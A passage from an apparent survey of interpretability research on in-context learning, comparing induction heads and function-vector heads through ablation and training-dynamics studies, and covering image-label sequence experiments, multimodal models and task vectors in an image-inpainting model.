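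The main tasks used artificial patterns with meaningless labels, so the models had to rely on the examples. In one task, repeating letters, such as "Q A Q A", are labeled "Foo" and random letters are labeled "Bar". In another, the label depends on the categories of two words. "Grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) is "Foo", while "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession) is "Bar". A harder version has four labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

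| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
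| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

With 3% of its heads removed, Llama performed close to chance on the repetition task. In the two-label word task, the researchers left out examples such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so the model couldn't succeed by matching a repeated word. The removed heads must therefore support a looser kind of matching.

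On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. Removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% when the task was judging whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film reviews, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, there was no such gap between induction heads and random ones.

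A narrower intervention left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Blocking this attention in 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. The heads' contribution therefore depends mostly on this attention pattern. But at the last colon, the blocked tokens are the labels that followed earlier colons. Function-vector heads attend to those labels too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads were acting as induction heads or function-vector heads.

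Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, had earlier found a looser connection in a much larger model, OPT-66B. They scored the importance of each of its 4,608 heads on 14 language tasks with zero, one or five examples, then removed heads starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. The total induction score of the remaining heads fell little over the first 20% of removals and dropped steeply only after 40%, so heads with high induction scores tended to be among the important ones.

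This is evidence only of overlap, since Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group. They also scored each head's importance using a gradient estimate of how much removing it would change the loss, ignoring the sign of the change. A head that *lowers* the probability of the right answer can therefore count as important.

Smaller models give similar results. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and tested them on word-level tasks from the function-vector research. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (a single head in models this small) lowered the average score by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5%, respectively. Removing random heads lowered it by about 4% in the two larger models but raised it by 17% in the smallest, so the measurements are noisy.

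Sabry and Belz also trained versions with short repeated sequences of random tokens mixed into the text. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous, but few-shot results did not consistently improve. Removing the induction heads did less damage in models trained on forward copies than in models trained only on natural text, so the extra copying data had apparently produced heads that the models relied on less.

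### Removing one kind and sparing the other

None of these researchers checked whether the induction heads they studied were also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt checked for this overlap in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by induction score and by function-vector score, and treated the top 2% of each ranking as the induction heads and function-vector heads.

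The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate groups. In seven of the 12 models they had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%, which is one to three heads in a model with 1,024 heads and about 20 in each group. But heads in one group also tended to score high on the measure for the other. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score.

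This correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret, because removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many of the best function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. For example, if the ranking by induction score begins A, B, C, D, E, and B and D are also top function-vector heads, then removing three induction heads with exclusion means removing A, C and E instead of A, B and C.

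Researchers removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured few-shot accuracy. They calculated the function-vector scores on 26 tasks not used for testing, to avoid picking heads that suited the test.

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. The effects of removing function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, as would be expected if the two sets increasingly overlapped. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output gave the same pattern.

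The results also suggest that function-vector heads in a fully trained model do not depend on input from the strongest induction heads. If they did, removing those induction heads would also have disabled the function-vector heads, unless other heads supplied the input instead.

However, exclusion is a rough control because it spares only 2% of the heads, while the correlation extends much further down the rankings, so a "function-vector head with a low induction score" may still be at the 93rd percentile for induction. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers and the induction score doesn't. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents leakage but doesn't remove this difference.

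### Why the studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier researchers credited induction heads with in-context learning: how they measured it, the size of the models they studied, and the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

The choice of measure and the model sizes largely explain why these results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference and ran their ablations only on small models. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, the ranking reversed in all but the smallest models. Removing induction heads with exclusion did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. Size also matters for few-shot accuracy, since removing either kind of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model.

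Neither reason applies to Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The remaining explanation is that a few of the ten heads they removed from Llama were both induction heads and function-vector heads, and that these might account for much of the lost accuracy. They didn't calculate function-vector scores, so this is a conjecture about their models.

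The choice of tasks may also explain the difference, in which case both results could be right for their own tasks. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the answer is always one of the labels in the prompt, and the model has to find the examples that resemble the query, which is close to what an induction head does. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a broader set, including tasks like naming capitals, where the answer has to come from the weights.

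Removing a group of heads can also have a small effect because large effects within the group cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. Among the heads whose effect depended on the examples' labels, some raised the score of the right label ("writers") and others lowered it ("cancellers"). In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the writers reduced the right label's lead in log-probability by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it.

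The models in this experiment were poor at the task. The 410-million-parameter model was right 54.6% of the time before Wang removed the cancellers and 61.4% afterwards (guessing would give about 50%). But the same problem could affect any group of heads, including induction heads, some of which lower the score of the token they attend to. So if removing a group does no more harm than removing random heads, that result describes only the group's net effect, and individual heads in it may still matter.

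### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

After an ablation, a model that has to answer "positive" or "negative" could choose the wrong label or say something else entirely, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind task recognition (knowing which labels are possible) and task learning (working out from the examples which label fits the query).

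Each label $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and the model computes the label's logit by comparing this vector with the final residual stream. If $a$ is a head's output, $y^*$ the right label and $P$ the projection onto the space that the label vectors span, the two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

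Suppose the vector for "positive", the right answer, is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0). The third number is unrelated to either label.

| Head | Output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 0) | 4.2 | 0 |
| B | (1, -1, 5) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Head A makes both labels more likely without favouring either. Most of Head B's output is unrelated to the labels, but the rest favours the correct one.

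Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of each kind from Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the task-recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the task-learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30%, but the model still nearly always answered with a label. When the letters of the example texts were scrambled, leaving only the labels to learn from, removing the task-learning heads had almost no effect, but removing the task-recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

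Induction heads overlapped far more with task-recognition heads than with task-learning heads, and removing them had much the same effect as removing task-recognition heads. On this account, induction heads help mainly by copying all the labels forward as candidates, which fits their attention pattern.

The distinction between task-recognition and task-learning heads also helps explain function vectors. Adding the summed outputs of the task-recognition heads to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to roughly the few-shot level, while the outputs of the task-learning heads helped less. The task-learning heads' outputs worked better when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, where there is no fixed set of labels. A vector that restores accuracy on a classification task may therefore do little more than indicate which labels are possible.

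But label recognition can't explain the drop in accuracy on Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks. They counted an answer as right if the model gave the right label a higher probability than the other labels, even if other words were more probable still. A model that no longer gave the labels a higher probability than other words could still have scored 100%. Since Llama's accuracy fell almost to chance, the removed heads must also have helped it distinguish "Foo" from "Bar". For tasks that depend on finding similar examples, this remains the best evidence that heads with high induction scores do more than raise the probability of the labels as a group.

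### Models with grown or looped depth

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with 3 billion parameters. The second was a grown model, which started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training until it had 36. The third was a looped model, which ran the same block of eight layers twice on every input and so had only 28 distinct layers.

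Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablation with exclusion on 19 few-shot tasks. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when they removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

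Layer duplication is a plausible reason. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished grown model, ten descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Copying layers early in training therefore spreads whatever the model has learned by then, and induction is among the first things it learns. The looped model similarly uses the same heads twice.

The researchers also removed 9% of the heads and measured the harm at each position in ordinary text. Just after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, but that harm soon levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually overtook it in the grown and looped models. This is consistent with induction heads copying from earlier occurrences, since a longer text contains more of them. It also helps explain why a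 measure based on the 500th token favours induction heads.

### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Ablating a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt therefore followed the heads through eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

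Two explanations have been proposed. Induction heads may be *precursors*, meaning that the model first learns induction, the simpler mechanism, then builds the more effective function-vector mechanism from it and largely stops using induction. Alternatively, function-vector heads may have *mixed roles*, combining induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention becomes more varied, even though they still perform induction when it is useful.

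Induction heads appear before function-vector heads become strong, and heads change only from the first type to the second. Both findings favour the explanation that induction heads are precursors of function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy also begins to rise at about the time induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are strong, so something else must support it at first. However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout, so they can't have developed from induction heads.

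Yin and Steinhardt's main objection to mixed roles is that removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still seriously harms performance. This objection is weaker than it looks, because they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, and the remaining heads could still perform some induction. The two explanations are also compatible, since different heads may have developed differently.

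A better test is to interfere with induction during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a 1-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the same context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the training loss. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" had appeared earlier, predicting "Dursley" after a later "Mrs" did not lower the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the incentive to copy.

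As intended, the model was poor at copying. At step 5,000, it correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5%, so losing training signal in general did not cause the drop. Only one of the model's 128 heads had an induction score above 0.8 at any point in training, compared with 12 in the normal model.

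The model with weak induction still learned to use few-shot examples, at about the same point in training as the normal model. Şahin and colleagues tested both on 34 tasks, such as translation and naming capitals, where the model has to produce an answer instead of copying one. The model with weak induction averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal one 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer appears among the examples, and a model can gain from copying it. With such examples excluded, the model with weak induction scored higher, at 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in it, and its few-shot accuracy still depended on them. On tasks whose answer was in the prompt, it generally did worse than the normal model, which supports the idea that the choice of tasks explains part of the dispute.

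This is strong evidence against the claim that a model needs a sudden burst of induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. A little induction may still be necessary, because one strong induction head and several weaker ones survived. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although two further runs showed similar trends. The researchers also stopped training at step 19,900, soon after the point at which function-vector heads appeared in the Pythia models. In those models, the heads kept strengthening until the end of training.

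Individual heads could still change from one job to the other, even if the change isn't necessary for the model to work. Şahin and colleagues found a possible reason why certain heads take up induction. They took a model with random, untrained weights and inserted the output of an early layer from a trained model, which carried information about previous tokens. The highest induction score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five induction heads at the end of normal training. Starting weights therefore seem to give some heads a slight tendency towards induction. If the same tendency also made a head suitable for carrying task information, that head could have a high induction score early in training and a high function-vector score later, without either mechanism having developed from the other.

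## Controlled training on sequences of images and labels

Şahin and colleagues interfered with one mechanism while a language model learned from ordinary text. With a small model and artificial data, researchers can control much more, such as how often items recur and whether their labels stay the same. Several groups have trained models this way on sequences that alternate images and labels and end with a query image, whose label the model has to give. An induction circuit can do the task by matching the query to an earlier image and copying the label that followed it.

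### Two ways to solve the same sequence

Chan and colleagues took their images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared in three of the eight example pairs. Another character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. The other sequences contained characters chosen at random.

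A model can solve a bursty sequence by looking up the label among the examples or by remembering it from earlier training. Both give the right answer, so Chan and colleagues tested for them separately. To test learning from context, they showed the model four drawings each of two characters absent from training, and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in every sequence. They compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so a model that recognised only which labels were possible would score 50%. To test memory, they used familiar characters and left the query's character out of the examples. Guessing would then be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

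### Data that favour learning from context

To learn new characters from context, the models needed both bursty sequences and many different characters in training. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the models learned new characters from context and the worse they remembered familiar ones. Increasing the number of characters had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved learning from context, and going to 12,800 (by rotating and mirroring the images) improved it further.

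Chan and colleagues were surprised that more variation among the drawings of a character also helped. Variation makes it harder to match the query to an example, but it apparently hindered memorising even more.

In most of these experiments, a model either learned from context or memorised, but not both. The exception came when some characters appeared much more often than others, with the frequency of the character of rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ was 1, roughly the value for words in natural language, the models did well at both. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common then make up about 29% of all appearances, compared with 0.08% if all characters are equally common. The models memorised those ten and used the context for new characters.

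The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same depth and size, trained on the same data, never learned from context at above-chance levels.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects in a much simpler model, with two attention layers of one head each and a small classifier on top. Random vectors, clustered into classes, replaced the images. Each sequence had eight pairs, and there were 32 possible labels.

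Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the model learned to pick one of the labels in the sequence, which raised its chance of being correct from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. The attention patterns of a previous-token head and an induction head appeared only at the jump. Reddy replaced both attention layers with a formula that had just two adjustable numbers, one for each head's attention. This model still showed the jump and depended on the data in the same ways, which is strong evidence that the jump comes from the induction circuit.

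A further simplification shows why the change is abrupt. For $N$ pairs and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the strength of attention to the previous token, $\beta$ is the strength of matching, and $\xi$ is how well the classifier reads the label that the head copies. The correct label leads the other labels in the sequence by $z$ and labels not in the sequence by $z'$.

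Suppose all three numbers start at zero. Changing $\beta$ or $\beta_1$ slightly then has no effect on the loss, because $\xi$ multiplies everything they influence. The loss has a slope only in $\xi$, of size $(L-N)/\big(L(2N+1)\big)$, or about 0.04 for 32 labels and eight pairs. The value of $\xi$ grows slowly as the model learns to favour labels in the sequence. Once $\xi$ is above zero, $\beta$ starts to affect the loss, and once $\beta$ is above zero, so does $\beta_1$. As each one grows, increasing the others reduces the loss more, and the loss suddenly drops.

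The formula also predicts that if every sequence contains all the possible labels, so that $L = N$, even the slope for $\xi$ is zero. When Reddy trained the reduced model on such sequences, only two of six runs learned to use the context, and the full model no longer learned to do so reliably either. Learning to pick any label from the context seems to help the model learn to pick the right one.

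### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how parts of the circuit depend on each other. They trained a model with two attention layers of eight heads each on sequences of two image-label pairs and a query image. The images came from a set of 50 Omniglot characters, which were given random labels in every sequence so that memorising the labels wouldn't help. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, then rose to 99.99%, and the model also correctly labelled characters it had never seen.

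Their main method was to fix chosen activations throughout training, as if the model already had part of the circuit. For example, suppose a model must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, and that all three start at 0.1. As $a$ increases, the loss initially falls at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$, or about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high. A long plateau in the loss followed by a drop therefore suggests that several parts each learn slowly until the others are in place, and a smooth curve suggests that only one part is left to learn.

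Singh and colleagues applied this to a model with a single active head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
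| Copying the label | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth fall |
| The previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of query to example, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy. But when Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, copying took longer to learn and matching did not. More characters had the opposite effect. (Supplying the whole previous-token head also kept its output separate from the rest of the residual stream, which may account for some of the speed-up in that row.)

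In the normal model, all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest could do the task alone with about 98% accuracy, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker heads together made up for it. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues suspected were a result of dropout. Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

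The model also did not need all eight heads in the layer, since each learned the task when it was the only one active there throughout training, although more slowly than all eight together. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to work. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were therefore many-to-many, and removing one head at a time would miss most of them.

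### When learning from context fades

A model may lose its ability to learn from context if each character keeps the same label throughout training. Chan and colleagues saw some models shift towards memorising, and *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that on Omniglot, the ability to learn rare characters from context first appears and then fades as the amount of training data grows.

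Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what replaces in-context learning as training continues. They trained a model on 12,800 characters with fixed labels, then tested it on sequences in which two characters had swapped labels. Early in training, the model followed the swapped labels in the context, but later it gave the fixed labels from training.

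The model's later strategy was to search the context for the label it had memorized and copy it. The model performed barely above chance when the right label was missing from the context. When the right label was present but next to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where heads began attending to their own position instead of the previous token. So a head can keep copying labels from the context after it has stopped doing induction, because what it matches depends on earlier heads.

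In-context learning persisted when the example and the query were the same drawing. Using the same image for both makes induction easier, and this matters even more for photographs.

### From handwritten characters to photographs

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, tried Chan and colleagues' recipe on three collections of more varied images: CIFAR-100 (small photographs), Caltech-101 (objects) and DTD (textures). Models trained on bursty sequences alone did not learn from context on any of them. Models did learn from context on all three when the researchers put exact copies of the query image among the context examples during training. The same happened on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 15, 50, 100 and 950 training classes.

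The proposed explanation is that matching images depends on information stored by a previous-token head, but that head is useless until the model can match images. Exact copies make matching trivial, so the previous-token head can develop. In a three-layer model trained on Omniglot, this head formed only when the training data included copies. The models then also had to classify new classes from several examples of each, so they had learned more than how to recognise the copied images from training.

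Text naturally contains exact repeats. Bratulić and colleagues counted many repeated phrases in three collections of training text, and this repetition may help explain why language models learn from context readily. The set of data properties that Chan and colleagues took from language was therefore incomplete for images, at least for models of this size trained from scratch.

Making memorisation harder also helped models learn from context. With only 200 Omniglot characters, bursty sequences produced no learning from context until the query had a wrong label in 20% of sequences. Conversely, starting with an image network already good at recognising images made memorising so easy that learning from context never appeared.

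This also helps explain how exact copies can help when Chan and colleagues found that more variation helps. Varied images make both memorising and matching harder. For simple characters, the effect on memorising seems to be stronger, while for photographs, matching becomes too hard to learn.

### Reusing the heads on other data

Training on random vectors and training on images can produce the same kind of circuit, but that doesn't show that the same heads could handle both. To test whether they could, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained a transformer only on sequences of random vectors. The last vector in each sequence was correlated with one earlier vector, and the model had to output a transformed version of the vector that followed the earlier one. As usual, a previous-token head and an induction head appeared when the loss dropped.

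They then froze the attention blocks and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot. The model quickly learned the image task. Its heads had never been trained on images, so they evidently perform a general matching operation that works on any items in a suitable format. This is better evidence for reuse than a similarity between two separately trained models, though the reuse still depends on new embeddings that translate the images into that format.

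### Two modalities in one sequence

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when a model is trained on a second kind of input after learning from the first. Both kinds were synthetic vectors, one with 64 numbers and the other with 32. The model, a two-layer transformer with the components of a modern language model, first learned from sequences of items and labels in the primary modality, which had 8,192 classes. The researchers then added a small network, the projector, to translate the secondary modality into the primary one's format. They trained on sequences of triples, each made up of a primary item, a secondary item and their shared label, in that order. Each sequence ended with a query, a pair of items without a label.

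The secondary modality needed far less variety than the primary one. With 8,192 classes in the primary modality, 256 in the secondary were enough for accuracy above 95% on new classes. Huang and colleagues argue that the first stage builds the induction circuit, so the second only has to learn how to feed new items into it. Larger models tended to memorise more when trained on one modality, but with two they needed less varied data to learn from context.

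This asymmetry depended on the order of training. When the model learned both modalities together from scratch, the secondary modality mattered more. With 2,048 classes in each modality and four examples per class in the context, accuracy was 0.59. Raising the number of primary classes to 16,384 gave an accuracy of 0.56, while raising the number of secondary classes instead gave 0.89. Huang and colleagues point out that the secondary item stands directly before the label, where a previous-token head would read it. Swapping the two items in each triple would directly test whether this position explains the result.

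To test whether the circuit is necessary, they removed the strongest head of each kind from the model trained in two stages:

| Model | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 |
| Without the previous-token head | 0.20 |
| Without the induction head | 0.06 |

These drops are larger than a failure of matching would explain. By default each context contained eight examples from two classes, so a model that copied either label at random would score about 0.5. A model that guessed among all 16 labels of the secondary modality would score 0.06. Without its induction head, the model apparently could not use the labels in the context at all. This is unsurprising in a two-layer model, because only attention can bring the labels to the query's position.

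It is less clear which modality the circuit matches. Replacing all the secondary items with zeros lowered accuracy to 0.34, and replacing all the primary items lowered it to 0.06. The model therefore used both, although zeros are also unlike anything in its training data. Huang and colleagues argue that the circuit still reads the item one position back, as it learned to do in the first stage, rather than the primary item two positions back. They describe the correlation between accuracy and attention two positions back as negligible, but their appendix gives it as 0.48, compared with 0.58 for one position back. The circuit could therefore still be reading the primary item directly from the label's position.

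Huang and colleagues repeated the second stage with real images as the secondary modality. The data had similar effects on Omniglot. On Mini-ImageNet, a small set of photographs, 16 classes gave an accuracy of about 0.58, which they count as evidence that little variety is needed. But with two classes per context, copying either label would give about 0.5. A pretrained image encoder helped here, and better encoders gave better results. Bratulić and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues' model had the circuit before it saw an image.

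### The check on Qwen2.5-VL-3B

Huang and colleagues also looked for the circuit in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model built on the text model Qwen2.5-3B, which let them compare each model's 576 heads one by one. Of the ten strongest previous-token heads in the vision-language model, seven were among the top 20 in the text model, whereas a random ranking would give 0.35 on average. The main text reports this overlap for previous-token and induction heads together, but the appendix gives it only for previous-token heads. The overlap is good evidence that these heads kept their attention pattern when the model was trained to take images, but not that they have the same function on images.

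The researchers then removed heads while the model labelled 50 query images, each with two possible answers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| Top five previous-token heads | 0.65 |
| Top five induction heads | 0.58 |
| Both groups | 0.56 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |

Fifty queries are few for differences of this size. The standard errors of the two main figures are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{50}} \approx 0.062, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{50}} \approx 0.070$$

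Both runs used the same queries, so the strength of the evidence for the 0.16 drop depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The drop is a net loss of eight right answers. If removing the heads spoiled eight answers and corrected none, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it spoiled 12 and corrected four, the figure would be about 8%. Huang and colleagues do not report these counts. If the runs had been independent, the drop would have a standard error of 0.093 and a 95% interval from about -0.02 to 0.34. The 0.65 is also odd, because 32 right answers out of 50 would be 0.64 and 33 would be 0.66.

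The appendix describes no control in which the researchers removed five random heads, so general damage to the model could explain the result. Even an effect specific to these heads would not show that they are induction heads. Huang and colleagues selected them because they attend from the last position to the examples' labels, and function-vector heads do that too.

In a final experiment, they trained the model further on 100 examples of the task. Attention to the previous token stayed flat, while the induction heads' attention to the correct labels rose along with accuracy. This matches the second stage in the small model, but the evidence is a correlation measured on only 16 examples.

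The small models also differ from Qwen2.5-VL in that each image or synthetic item enters the transformer as a single vector. A separate network has already processed the visual input, and the heads only match whole items. These experiments therefore do not show whether or how heads compare image patches. In Qwen2.5-VL, a photograph takes up many tokens, and a head that attends one position back from a label can read at most one of them. Before an induction circuit could match whole photographs there, other parts of the model would have to gather each photograph's content into a position that the circuit can read.

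## Task vectors in an image-inpainting model

Bar and colleagues prompted an inpainting model with example grids. The example, the query and the answer are all images, and each takes up many tokens. Hojel and colleagues searched this model for task vectors, which makes their study the closest image-only counterpart to the work on function vectors.

### How the model fills the grid

Bar and colleagues call the model MAE-VQGAN. Its prompt is a single image of 224 by 224 pixels. For segmentation, which separates an object from its background, the top row could show a photograph of a cat beside the cat's shape in white on black. The bottom row would then show a photograph of another cat beside the blank.

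Each image patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so each quarter of the grid holds 49 tokens. A 24-layer encoder processes the CLS token and the 147 tokens of the three visible quarters. An eight-layer decoder then takes the encoder's output and 49 placeholder tokens for the blank quarter. Every layer has 16 heads, for a total of 512. For each placeholder, the decoder predicts an entry from a fixed codebook of visual tokens, and a separate VQGAN turns these entries into pixels. The model's output therefore comes from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model's does, but its input patches do not.

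The model learned to predict the codebook entries of randomly hidden image patches. Its training data had no task labels, but it included figures from computer-vision papers, which often show a photograph next to its segmentation or outline. Bar and colleagues measured segmentation by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and correct shapes divided by the total area they cover. With one example, the model scored between 0.24 and 0.30 on four sets of photographs. Training on the figures was essential, since the same architecture scored at most 0.07 when trained on ordinary photographs alone. Copying the example's output into the blank scored 0.13 to 0.18.

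### No last token

MAE-VQGAN fills all 49 blank positions at once, and its encoder never receives the blank. The model therefore has no counterpart to the last token of a text prompt, where Todd and colleagues, and Hendel and colleagues, looked for a representation of the task. Hojel and colleagues had to consider every head at every position, in both the encoder and the decoder.

They also objected that the function-vector method tests heads one at a time and so misses joint effects. But testing every combination is infeasible, because 512 heads allow $2^{512}$ combinations, a number with 155 digits, and the choice of positions adds more.

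### Averages and a score

The procedure starts in the same way as for function vectors. Hojel and colleagues ran the model on 100 one-example prompts and averaged each head's output at each position, separately for each task. They then looked for outputs that differ between tasks but stay similar within a task. If $h_i$ is the output of one head at one position and $\mu_{i,j}$ is its average on task $j$, the score is

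$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_j(\mu_{i,j})}{\operatorname{mean}_j \operatorname{Var}(h_i \mid \text{task } j)}$$

Suppose that two heads each output a single number, and that there are two prompts per task:

| Head | Segmentation | Colouring | Variance between task averages | Variance within a task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6 | 10, 12 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2, 10 | 3, 11 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.016 |

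Head A's output indicates the task, while head B's depends mostly on the particular images. (The formula printed in the paper has the variance over *all* prompts on top. With equally many prompts per task, that ratio can't fall below 1, but the reported scores go down to 0.02, so the researchers presumably calculated the version above.)

The highest score, 2.17, came from a head in the decoder whose outputs clustered visibly by task. Two heads picked at random scored 0.23 and 0.13, and their outputs showed almost no clustering.

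However, Hojel and colleagues acknowledge that a head would score well merely by responding to colour, because segmentations are black and white and the other tasks' outputs are photographs. When they inserted the averages at the highest-scoring places, the model did worse than when they used randomly chosen places. They used the score mainly to build intuition and to narrow down a simpler search, and their main method doesn't need it.

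### Learning where to insert the averages

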